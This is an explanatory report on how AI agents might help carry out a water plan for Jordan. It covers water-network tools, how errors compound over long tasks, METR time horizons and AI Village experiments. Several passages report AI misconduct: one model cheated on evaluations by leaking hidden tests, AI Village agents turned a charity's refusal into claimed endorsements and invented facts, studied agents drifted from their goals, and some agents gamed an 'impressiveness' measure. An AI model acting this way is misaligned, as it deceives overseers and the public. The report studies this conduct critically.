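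The researchers wrote questions about three benchmark networks, including the Cypriot network from the leak-detection competition. In its best set-up, the system answered every simple question, such as how many pumps a network has. It did worse on questions that needed a simulation, and worst on those that changed the network first, such as what happens to the highest pressure if a certain pipe closes. Planning repairs relies on this last kind of question, and the system answered none of them with a short prompt and no retries. Retries help only when the code crashes. If the model confuses a pipe's name with its position in the program's internal list, the code may run normally and give the result for the wrong pipe.

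The proof of concept for Amman by Fasha and colleagues also uses EPANET. It simulated a very large burst, about a fifth of the district's normal demand, but pressure at the burst fell by only 3 centimetres of water because two large reservoirs kept the network full. Flow rose by at most 10.5% in any pipe, below the 25% change that the team's wider design gives as an example of when to raise an alarm. The test instead flagged any pipe whose flow changed by more than one litre a second. This works in a simulation because the leak is the only difference between the two runs. In a real district, demand changes every hour and meters have errors, so the same limit could cause many false alarms.

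WaterAdmin goes further by controlling pumps and valves, though again only in a simulation. Wen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WaterAdmin*, argue that a language model is too slow for this job and may propose physically impossible actions. They therefore use ChatGPT-4o to forecast demand in each area, on a scale from 0 to 4, from descriptions of local events such as a sports match. A separate machine-learning program combines the forecast with sensor readings to set the pumps and valves. They trained this program by changing its settings slightly in opposite directions, running EPANET each time, and adjusting the settings towards the better result.

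They tested it on a network of 97 nodes. The target pressure was 60 psi (about 4 bar), and any pressure below 20 psi or above 100 psi counted as a violation.

| Controller | Too high | Too low | Energy per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPANET's built-in rules | 93.49% | 3.09% | 30.01 MWh |
| Machine learning alone | 19.56% | 17.73% | 2.96 MWh |
| WaterAdmin, 2-hour forecast | 12.99% | 20.46% | 2.03 MWh |
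| WaterAdmin, 6-hour forecast | 7.57% | 14.95% | 0.85 MWh |

With a six-hour forecast, WaterAdmin used 71.2% less energy than machine learning alone. But pressure was too low almost five times as often as under the built-in rules, and low pressure leaves homes without water. A utility in Amman, where many homes have only a few hours of supply each week, might reasonably prefer the built-in rules, even though they waste energy. ChatGPT-4o made up the example events to fit recorded levels of demand, so the test doesn't show how well real event listings would predict water use.

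### Building models of rivers

A hydrological model estimates how much rain ends up in a river and when. Setting one up for a new basin means collecting terrain, weather and river data, choosing starting values, running the model and comparing its output with measured flow. *AQUAH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that does all of this from a single request, such as a request to simulate floods in the Little Bighorn basin from 2020 to 2022. The agent downloads the data, reads maps to choose a river gauge, runs a model named CREST and writes a report. It works mainly in the United States, where the necessary public data exists. If a file is missing, the agent issues a notice and uses a default value. These defaults would matter much more in a country where many files are missing.

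Hydrologists and a language model scored the reports out of ten, and the hydrologists did not know which language model had produced each one. Average scores for the five language models ranged from 6.1 to 7.0. The reports scored higher for clarity than for their simulation results, which earned 4.7 to 5.9. Readers could therefore easily trust a report more than its simulation results justify.

Modellers can improve the results through calibration, which means adjusting settings such as how much water the soil holds until simulated flow matches the record. *HydroAgent* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial models on this task, using CREST and four American river gauges. It measured the match with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which works like the forecast score described earlier: 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than predicting the river's average flow every time.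 Each agent had 20 rounds of up to ten simulations. At one gauge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.75 and Claude Opus 4.7 nearly the same, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 finished below zero. (The abstract presents this range as an average over four gauges, but the results section gives it for one.) The human expert scored 0.85. Opus 4.7 was the only model to match the expert, and it did so at only one gauge. The expert's scores also reflect the help of a program that searches for good settings automatically.

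Several agents stopped too early, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which stopped after one round. Others correctly recognised that a river's flow fell too quickly after a flood, but they adjusted the channel settings when the soil settings mostly control this. Li and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on past calibrations and then on feedback from the simulator. Training raised its score at all four gauges but did not make it dependable. At one gauge, the score rose only from −1.41 to −0.84, which is still worse than predicting the average.

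People decided how to judge the result in both of these systems, but Fang and colleagues left that to the agent as well. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, four research questions and the data. One question was how to use information about reservoir releases to predict flow downstream. The agent chose the models, the test period and what counted as an improvement.

The agent worked on each question with three versions of the harness. The first was Codex's ordinary harness, and the second added HydroMind's modelling tools, which include 84 ready-made models and save the settings and results of every run. The third also added a research procedure that required the agent to write a plan before running any models and record every change to the plan. In one experiment, a model ran out of memory during training. The agent reduced the number of examples processed at once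 for all the models and repeated all nine training runs, because changing this setting for only one model would have made the comparison unfair.

The researchers then recalculated every claim that one method was better than, worse than or similar to another, and checked that the code had made the comparison the agent described.

| Harness | Claims that failed | Reservoir question | Other three questions |
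|---|---|---|---|
| Codex alone | 7 of 23 (30%) | 6 of 9 | 1 of 14 |
| With modelling tools | 4 of 20 (20%) | 2 of 4 | 2 of 16 |
| With tools and research procedure | 2 of 41 (5%) | 2 of 5 | 0 of 36 |

Every failed claim treated a difference as real when it could have been due to chance, and only one also had a mistake in what the code compared. The research procedure was the only one of the three harnesses with which the agent set its own acceptance tests before it saw the final results. For example, it required a minimum improvement that was also statistically significant.

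The fall from 30% to 5% overstates the improvement on hard problems, because the fullest harness produced many more claims on questions where few claims failed anyway. On the reservoir question, two of its five claims still failed. The agent tried each question only once with each harness, and the researchers who checked the claims had developed HydroMind. The result is still useful for a planner, because writing down in advance what counts as an improvement takes very little effort.

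### How much of the Jordan plan these systems cover

The next table compares the systems with the eleven sub-tasks in the Jordan task tree.

| System | Where the developers tested it | Who set the goal | Closest sub-task for Jordan |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaterCopilot | 30 questions on real documents and live data | The developers wrote the questions | A2, water accounts |
| LLM-EPANET | Simulated networks | Researchers wrote the questions | C2, planning repairs |
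| Amman proof of concept | Simulated district | Researchers chose the burst | C1, finding losses |
| WaterAdmin | Simulated network | Researchers set the pressure and energy targets | None |
| AQUAH | Simulations of real US basins | A user names the basin and dates | A2 |
| HydroAgent | Simulations against past river records | Researchers set the target score | A2 |
| HydroMind | Models tested on past river records | Researchers asked the questions, and the agent chose the tests | A2 |

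None of the systems in the table chose its own goal, and no test involved running a real utility. Three of the seven systems help mainly with river flow, while Jordan's largest unknown is groundwater. Fang and colleagues cite a multi-agent system that calibrates groundwater models, but even a well-calibrated model needs pumping records, which are missing for unmetered wells.

A general research agent could check the National Water Carrier's dates (B1) almost alone if someone read its sources. Research agents and water models could also do much of the work on A2, on finding towns that could reuse wastewater (B2) and on ranking districts by how much water they lose (C1), but each of these three tasks needs local measurements that may not exist.

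The other seven sub-tasks need a decision, public money or physical work. An agent can draft a tariff or compare versions of the budget, but a crew still has to dig up the pipes, and a government has to persuade farmers to accept meters.

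## How reliability falls as tasks get longer

To help carry out a water plan, an agent would have to complete hundreds of steps, many of which depend on earlier ones. Even an agent that gets only one step in 100 wrong will probably make a mistake somewhere in a chain that long.

### Small errors over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a task succeeds only if all n of its steps are right. If the errors are independent, the chance of success is

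pⁿ

At 99% reliability per step, the agent completes 100 steps about 37% of the time and 300 steps about 5% of the time. The longest chain it can complete half the time has ln 0.5 / ln p steps, where p is the probability of completing each step. That is 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. The improvement looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent handle tasks ten times as long, an effect Akshit Sinha and colleagues highlight in their 2025 paper *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

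Checking each step can help as much as a better model. Suppose an acceptance test catches nine errors in ten and never rejects good work, and the agent repeats any step that fails the test. By the earlier formula for the share of passes that are good, the share of steps that end up right is

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.1) ≈ 99.9%

The agent then completes 300 steps about 74% of the time instead of 5%, or 72% if it can repeat each step only once.

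This calculation assumes that there are no false alarms, that the agent can always try again, that errors are independent and that a single wrong step ruins the task. Allowing for false alarms changes the result least. If the test also rejected 5% of good work, the agent would still succeed about 73% of the time, though it would repeat many more steps. Those repeats could make a water plan very slow, because testing a measure such as a cap on pumping can take a whole season.

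The agent can't always retry a failed step. It can redraft a tender repeatedly, but not after the ministry has signed a contract with the winner. If 20 of the 300 steps allow no second attempt, the chance of success falls from 74% to 62%.

Errors in a water plan would often have a common cause. An agent that confuses withdrawal with consumption will make the same mistake in the account for every basin, and rerunning it won't help. A test that catches 90% of random slips may catch none of these errors, especially if the same model wrote the test. But at the same average error rate, clustered errors also leave more projects with no mistakes. If half of an agent's projects had no errors and the other half had a 2% error rate per step, the average would be 1%, but about half of the projects would get through 300 steps without a mistake.

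The last assumption is too pessimistic for most plans because some errors, such as a wrong figure for one small well, hardly matter. Others, such as a wrong opening date for the National Water Carrier, could upset the whole budget. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how quickly small errors add up than for predicting whether a particular plan will succeed.

### Measuring tasks in human time

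The steps in a real task are hard to count, because one agent may write a whole program in a single action while another takes twenty. METR instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time.

To find this length, METR has each agent attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with six separate runs per task. For most tasks, METR also pays professionals to do the same work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a logistic curve, which in its usual form is

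P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve crosses 80%.

A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 16 hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since many agents could share them out. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

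The table shows how much the 50% horizon has grown. The first four rows come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), which introduced a larger set of 228 tasks. METR later corrected a curve-fitting mistake, so its current values for these models differ somewhat. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
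|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The intervals are wide for the best models because those models can do nearly all of the tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it can do. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest. Lee reports that David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

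*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. The update added tasks that take people much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. The week presumably refers to the 50% horizon, METR's usual headline figure.

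### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

A user who needs a water account to be right would hardly accept a 50% chance of success. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert the 50% horizon into stricter ones in his 2025 essay *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. This is the pⁿ model with minutes in place of steps. If λ is the failure rate, the chance of getting through a task of length t is

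S(t) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is again the 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives

t = h × ln(1/0.8) / ln 2 ≈ 0.32h

so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. The same calculation for 99% gives about 1/69 of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of a little over five hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes.

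Claude Mythos Preview's actual 80% horizon is shorter than Ord's model predicts, at about three hours, or four in the version of METR's chart shown in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. GPT-5 has a similar gap. METR originally put its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% reliability and 25 minutes for 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (2025) on the forum LessWrong. Ord's model would predict 44 minutes at 80%.

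A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR looked at tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

To see how this widens the gap, suppose half of all tasks suit an agent well, with a half-life of 100 hours, and the other half suit it badly, with a half-life of 5 hours. Its overall success rate is

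S(t) = ½ × 2^(−t/100) + ½ × 2^(−t/5)

The agent's average success rate falls to 80% on tasks that take 3.4 hours, because at that length it fails more than a third of the tasks that suit it badly. The average falls to 50% at about 16 hours, where the agent succeeds on 90% of the tasks that suit it and 11% of the others. Averaging tasks with different constant failure rates always shortens the 80% horizon relative to the 50% horizon.

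In this example, the agent's average success rate is 73%, but its chance of success is 97% for one kind of task and 50% for the other. For someone assigning a five-hour task, knowing which kind it is would be much more useful than knowing the average.

METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. A ministry might want 99% reliability before letting an agent place orders, so this leaves a gap in the evidence it would need.

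### What the horizon leaves out

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored much lower when people judged the whole piece of work.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes several differences that METR had listed between its tasks and real ones. None of METR's tasks involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few involve lasting harm from a single mistake. With a water plan, farmers and ministries respond to it, the water and money are limited, and some mistakes are permanent. Witkin concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. That fits METR's own warning that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. But dismissing the trend altogether would go too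 far, because agents have also improved at real research tasks.

The professionals METR pays have about five years of experience on average, but they are new to each project, and METR compares them to new employees or freelancers. An engineer who has worked at Amman's water utility for years might do a "two-hour" task much faster, so a time horizon measured in METR's hours overstates how much of that engineer's day an agent could replace.

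The November update tested tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a measure of water scarcity is more like these tasks than like fixing a computer program.

Cheating can also change the measurement. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On its ReAct harness, METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

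METR found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated these attempts. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, of which 40 succeed honestly, 20 succeed by cheating and 40 fail. The success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success and 50% if the evaluators discard those attempts, so the 50% horizon could be below, above or exactly at that length. Treating cheating as failure is the most useful choice for a planner, who needs finished work, but it may understate what the agent could have done if it hadn't cheated.

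### Success on real research tasks

OpenAI has estimated how often coding agents complete its researchers' own tasks without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports these rates by the time a person would need:

| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures offer a rough test of Ord's model. With a constant failure rate, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. A success rate of 46% on the shorter tasks would therefore imply about 21% on the longer ones, but the agents managed 35%. The same calculation for March gives 5%, but the agents managed 13%. A mix of easy and hard tasks would also explain this slower decline, and OpenAI's breakdown by type of work shows a wide spread. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching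 one and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

Using data from OpenAI and Google, Naam estimated 80% horizons for real work inside the companies. He estimated about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google. These are 33 and 41 times shorter, respectively, than estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements. He takes this as evidence that the well-known charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice.

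His comparison is a good reason not to apply METR's hours directly to a workplace, but part of the gap comes from how the two sources measure human time. By one estimate Naam cites, an expert in a field may be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses. If that held for OpenAI's researchers, a roughly threefold gap would remain. Either problem could affect a water agency, so it would learn more from trying an agent on 50 of its own past tasks than from any published horizon.

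### Errors that lead to more errors

In the pⁿ model, an agent is as likely to make a mistake on step 200 as on step 2. Sinha and colleagues tested whether this is true of language models. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number. In each turn, the model received one or more of the words and had to add their numbers to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

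Accuracy fell in later turns, even for models that made almost no mistakes at the start. Larger models kept the total correct for much longer. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the more the model made next, and increasing model size alone did not remove this effect. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

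The effect of earlier mistakes on later ones matters most when someone can still repair the task, because later mistakes make no difference once a wrong step has ruined it. Suppose an agent enters the wrong units for one of Jordan's basins and an engineer spots the error a day later. If the faulty work stayed in the agent's context, the agent may have made more mistakes in the next five basins than it would have otherwise. Restarting the agent with a corrected file may therefore be safer than adding a correction at the end of a long conversation.

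The position of an error also matters. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with chains of database links, agents that chose greedily usually left the correct path within the first few decisions and rarely got back to it. Agents that looked ahead made their first mistake later and recovered more often. A planner with limited time for checking should probably spend more of it on early decisions, such as which measure of scarcity to use.

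An agent can also carry out every step competently but drift from its original goal. Rauno Arike and colleagues tested for this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). They gave agents a goal in a simulated stock-trading job, then pressured them to pursue competing goals. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. Drift correlated with the agents' growing tendency to repeat patterns in the text as the context became longer.

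Newer models resist this pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Achyutha Menon and colleagues found that recent models mostly kept to their goals in the same simulated job. But many drifted when the researchers had them continue from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. A water plan that lasts for years would pass through many sessions and several models, so a new agent could inherit its predecessor's mistaken priorities along with its notes. For example, if the earlier agent had gradually turned from saving groundwater to finishing as many pipe repairs as possible, its successor might treat the repairs as the goal. Giving the new agent the original goal and a list of verified results, instead of the full history, would reduce this risk.

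Agents with the same average accuracy can also differ in how consistently they solve a given task. Suppose two agents each average 60% on a set of 100 tasks. The first always solves the same 60 tasks, while the second has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt. If a utility runs the same task every day for five days, the first agent gets it right every day for 60 of the tasks, but the second has only about an 8% chance of doing so for any task. The utility can also learn which tasks to give the first agent.

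*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Stephan Rabanser and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve measures of reliability, which cover whether an agent gives consistent results, copes with small changes to a task, fails predictably and avoids serious harm when it fails. Across 14 models and two benchmarks, recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. The models were older than today's best, so the size of the gap may have changed, but the result shows why a higher average score is not enough reason to give an agent longer unsupervised tasks.

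It is still unclear how these causes combine. Chen and colleagues call it an open question whether reliability over long tasks follows any general theory. They also note that the harness often limits an agent more than its model does, so the same model may have very different error rates at two water utilities with different harnesses.

### A million steps without an error

In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues showed that an AI system can complete a long chain of steps without error. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, they used a system called MAKER to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. MAKER made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model.

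Each call to the model decided a single move. The model received the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one, so no call had to read a long history. The system collected answers until one move led every other by a set number of votes, k. It threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were more likely to contain mistakes.

If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers happen to agree with one another, the chance that the vote picks the right move is

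1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For example, a model that gets 99.8% of moves right would make a mistake about every 500 moves on its own and would have practically no chance of finishing. Requiring a lead of two votes would let it complete all the moves about 1.5% of the time, and requiring a lead of three would raise that to about 99%. The extra vote helps so much because an error then needs one more wrong answer to go undetected.

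Few real tasks meet the conditions that made this possible. The researchers already knew a rule that solves the puzzle and gave it to the model. The position fits in a few lines and contains everything needed for the next move. A wrong answer does almost no harm, because the system moves a disc only after the vote. Every step has one correct answer, and the model usually finds it.

Voting lowers accuracy when the model is usually wrong. If only 40% of its answers are right and the wrong ones agree, voting until one answer leads by three picks the right answer 23% of the time. Asking a model 100 times how farmers will respond to a cap on pumping would show which answer it tends to give, but would provide no new evidence about farmers.

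Parts of a water plan could still use this method. An agent might have to copy the permitted volume from each of 1,000 well licences into a table. Each licence has a correct figure, the agent can easily read it several times, and nobody acts on the table until it is complete. By METR's definition, though, this is a short task repeated many times. The agent has no known rule to follow for the longer chain of steps from the table to a cap on consumption.

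### Crashes, delays and a changing world

An agent can also fail because a computer restarts or a message gets lost. These failures become more likely the more calendar time a task takes, even if it involves little work. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) gives the example of an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for the delivery. The work itself might take a person an hour, so METR would call it a short task.

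Durable execution is a method for surviving such interruptions. The software keeps a permanent record of the result of every step that involves the outside world:

```
for step in plan:
    if step is in the record:
        result = record[step]
    else:
        result = run(step)
        record[step] = result
```

After a crash, the program restarts from the beginning but skips the steps in the record and uses their saved results. The agent doesn't have to ask for new quotes or contact the manager again. The record serves the same purpose as the stable units in Simon's parable of the watchmakers, since an interruption destroys only the unfinished step.

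If the software crashes after the agent has acted but before recording the result, it will repeat the step, and the manufacturer may receive two deliveries. Developers usually give each order a unique reference number so that the supplier can recognise and ignore a repeat. This works if the supplier's system checks the numbers, but a similar safeguard is harder to arrange for an email to 500 farmers.

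Prakash warns that a durable system can still be incorrect. The agent may never learn the outcome of an action, and the world may change while it waits. For example, if an agent had saved the National Water Carrier's old opening date, a durable system would return that date after every restart.

The chance of such changes also grows with time. Suppose a plan relies on 20 facts, such as prices, permits and reservoir levels, and each has a 2% chance of changing in any week. The chance that none has changed after ten weeks is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2%. Even an agent that never made a mistake or crashed would almost certainly be working from at least one outdated fact.

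A harness can reduce this problem by giving each saved fact an expiry date and rechecking the important ones before any step that is hard to undo. Before signing a contract for 10,000 water meters, for instance, the agent could confirm the price, the budget and the list of districts. It would also need to check that the manager who approved the purchase six weeks earlier still approves. The agent can look up a new price itself, but if a drought or a new government has changed what people want from the plan, someone with the authority to set the goal has to decide whether the agent should continue.

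## What agents did when given broad real-world goals

Some researchers have given agents a broad goal, several weeks and access to the internet to see what they would do, because formulas and short tests can't show this. In one trial, a group of agents had the goal of reducing global poverty as much as they could, which is very similar to reducing water scarcity.

### Why test agents in the open

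*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "open-world evaluation" for a long test in a real setting. People run the test only a few times and judge it mainly by reading logs of what the agent did. They may also step in to clear obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested.

They argue that benchmarks, the large sets of automatically graded tasks on which developers usually report results, can overstate ability. If a task is defined precisely enough for a program to grade, developers can also train a model on it. The model can then improve more on tasks that resemble the benchmark than on other tasks. Most benchmarks, like METR's tasks, also leave out much of the messiness of real work.

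Benchmarks can understate ability as well. An agent may fail because a website blocks it with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out programs, and nobody can solve these by hand across hundreds of runs. Benchmarks also measure average performance on a modest budget, while a government that wants early warning needs to know how well agents can perform at their best, with plenty of money and some help. One of the projects described below cost $20,000, so a hundred repeats would cost $2 million.

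The same water test could make an agent look more or less capable than it is. An agent might write excellent tenders for leak repairs because it had trained on similar ones, and fail to collect well licences because the ministry's website blocks automated visitors.

### Two weeks to reduce global poverty

AI Village is a long-running project of AI Digest, a group that tracks what AI systems can do. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a Google account, and the agents coordinate in a group chat. On 20 October 2025, an organiser gave them the goal "Reduce global poverty as much as you can". The message set no budget and did not define poverty or success. The agents ran on models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, including o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several versions of Claude.

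AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) is a day-by-day account by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind one of the agents. It carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies.

According to the account, the agents first made a strategy document and a spreadsheet of government benefits, such as food assistance in the United States, health insurance in India and Bolsa Família payments in Brazil. They then decided to build a benefits screener, a website where people enter their circumstances and see which benefits they may qualify for. The sub-tasks were to turn the eligibility rules into code, build the site, publish it and promote it. The project suited the agents because they could write software but could not visit people or change laws.

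They spent most of the first week trying to get the site online. Their computers did not share files, so they passed code through the chat, and some of them downloaded error pages, thinking they were parts of the program. On 24 October, o3 published a version with a broken link to the document on Brazil. Another agent suspected that o3's test had checked only whether the server responded, not whether the page showed the right document. An organiser later pointed out that the agents had spent the day checking the same broken site and suggested that they divide the work.

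In the second week, Claude Opus 4.1 built another screener, which covered six countries and more than 15 benefits. It went online on 27 October, behind a password. The agents prepared a publicity campaign with separate messages for different Reddit forums, but Reddit blocked their connection and no human helper was available to post for them. On 28 October they switched to email and, according to the account, contacted more than 50 organisations that day. They followed up with reminders marked "TODAY ONLY", but no organisation adopted the screener.

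The agents spent their last day on one formatting error. A line in the file that controlled automatic publishing needed two more spaces at the start. Claude Opus 4.1 corrected its own copy but had no working credentials to upload it. Another agent, o3, generated six access tokens, but all of them apparently lost characters when they were copied. The error was still there when the deadline passed.

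GitHub, which hosted the code, may have been partly at fault, as the account suggests, but AI Digest says that in an earlier week nobody could reproduce 48% of the bugs that Village agents had reported. The repair would probably have made little difference anyway, because one screener had already been online for four days and the account found no users.

### How a refusal became an endorsement

*What Do We Tell the Humans?*, an investigation by AI Village's organisers, reports that the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, for the poverty goal and a later goal to create a popular puzzle game. The agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached anyone. Many charities may never have received an email, which is at least as likely a reason for their silence as the one the day-by-day account suggests, that they needed more time.

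The charity Heifer International did reply. Two of its representatives separately said only that they could not accept the request and that their selection process was complex. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed that Heifer had reviewed the screener. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the screener, and that they could use this as "social proof".

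The agents exaggerated the claim as they repeated it. In some emails they wrote that Heifer found the screener valuable, and in one that a senior director had tested it. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and invented one or two other charities that were about to do so. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an article in the magazine Asterisk by Kozobarich, an outside observer, quotes a claim that Heifer's teams were using the screener to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. Kozobarich describes the refusal as probably automated, although the organisers report two answers from different people. Both sources agree that Heifer did not endorse the screener.

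Even the model-written account repeats the first false step in the error. It says that Heifer "had at least reviewed the screener", and someone who read only that page would believe it.

The way the agents store memories helps explain how this happened. According to Kozobarich, an agent decides what to save after every 40 actions and shortens its notes when they get too long. The notes often keep a conclusion without the evidence or doubts, and other agents then build on it. But Claude Opus 4.1 had both the refusal it received from Heifer and Sonnet's claim of validation in its notes, and still wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool around the world.

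The shared false claim does not explain all of the false statements. In the emails about the puzzle game, the agents had no such claim to copy. Most of them were accurate at first but started to invent facts after about five to ten messages, such as that many teachers already used the game in class. The models also differed. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven accurate emails, while GPT-5 sent seven that included false endorsements.

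When the organisers first investigated, they found no case in which an agent wrote that it intended to deceive someone and then did so. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports a later search of 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning. It found 64 cases, about one summary in 1,700, in which an agent stated an intention to make something up and then did, such as reporting a web address that did not exist. The investigation of the Heifer emails found no such statement, so a monitor that checks only for stated intentions would have missed those emails.

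The organisers have since told the agents not to send unsolicited messages. An agent promoting a water plan could just as easily report a ministry's polite refusal as official approval, and a donor who received that claim by email would have no quick way to check it.

### Better models, less money

AI Village has twice given agents the goal of raising money for charity. In spring 2025, four agents raised $1,984 over 38 days for two health charities, Helen Keller International and Malaria Consortium. In 2026, newer agents raised $510 for Doctors Without Borders, although they produced several websites, a promotional video and a quiz.

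AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) attributes the difference mainly to the audience. In 2025, most of the money came from viewers, who could chat with the agents, help them and encourage them. By 2026, the organisers had closed the chat to humans, and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. The agents also aimed most of their publicity at other AI agents. On one small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote all but 190 of the 187,460 comments.

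The sums raised also depend on very few donors. Partway through the second campaign, Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026), one of the agents, reported $115 from three supporters. A single $1,500 donation could have closed the gap between the two years. A fairer test would randomly send each visitor to a page by the old agents or one by the new agents, much as the Georgia utility randomly chose which households received its letters.

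In February 2026, the agents had a week to get a park cleaned and relied on cooperative people to pick up the litter. According to AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*, they got 13 volunteers to sign up, one of whom organised a group of her own. They also corrected addresses that would have sent volunteers to the wrong park. An organiser's message in AI Digest (2026) confirms that the clean-ups took place.

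The closest repeat of the poverty goal ran for a week in June 2026. AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026) reports that a group of the most capable agents built a first-aid guide on 14 topics, made it work offline and got Bing to list it. Less capable agents in a second group ran millions of pointless calculations to raise a measure of "impressiveness", until an organiser stopped them. Like the poverty agents in 2025, the first group chose to put information online. The Bing listing meant that people could find the guide, but it doesn't show whether the guide relieved anyone's suffering.

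From 6 July to 6 November 2026, each agent had its own goal to maximise. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2026) credits Claude Opus 5 with disproving about 480 mathematical conjectures and publicly retracting claims that turned out to be wrong. That total is easier to trust than most such counts because anyone can check a counterexample, though many of the conjectures may have been unimportant. Gemini 3.8 Flash built a record of more than 54,000 jobs, but the number is weak evidence that the jobs were worth doing. DeepSeek-V3.2 kept inventing figures, which other agents corrected.

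### An app, a compiler and a browser

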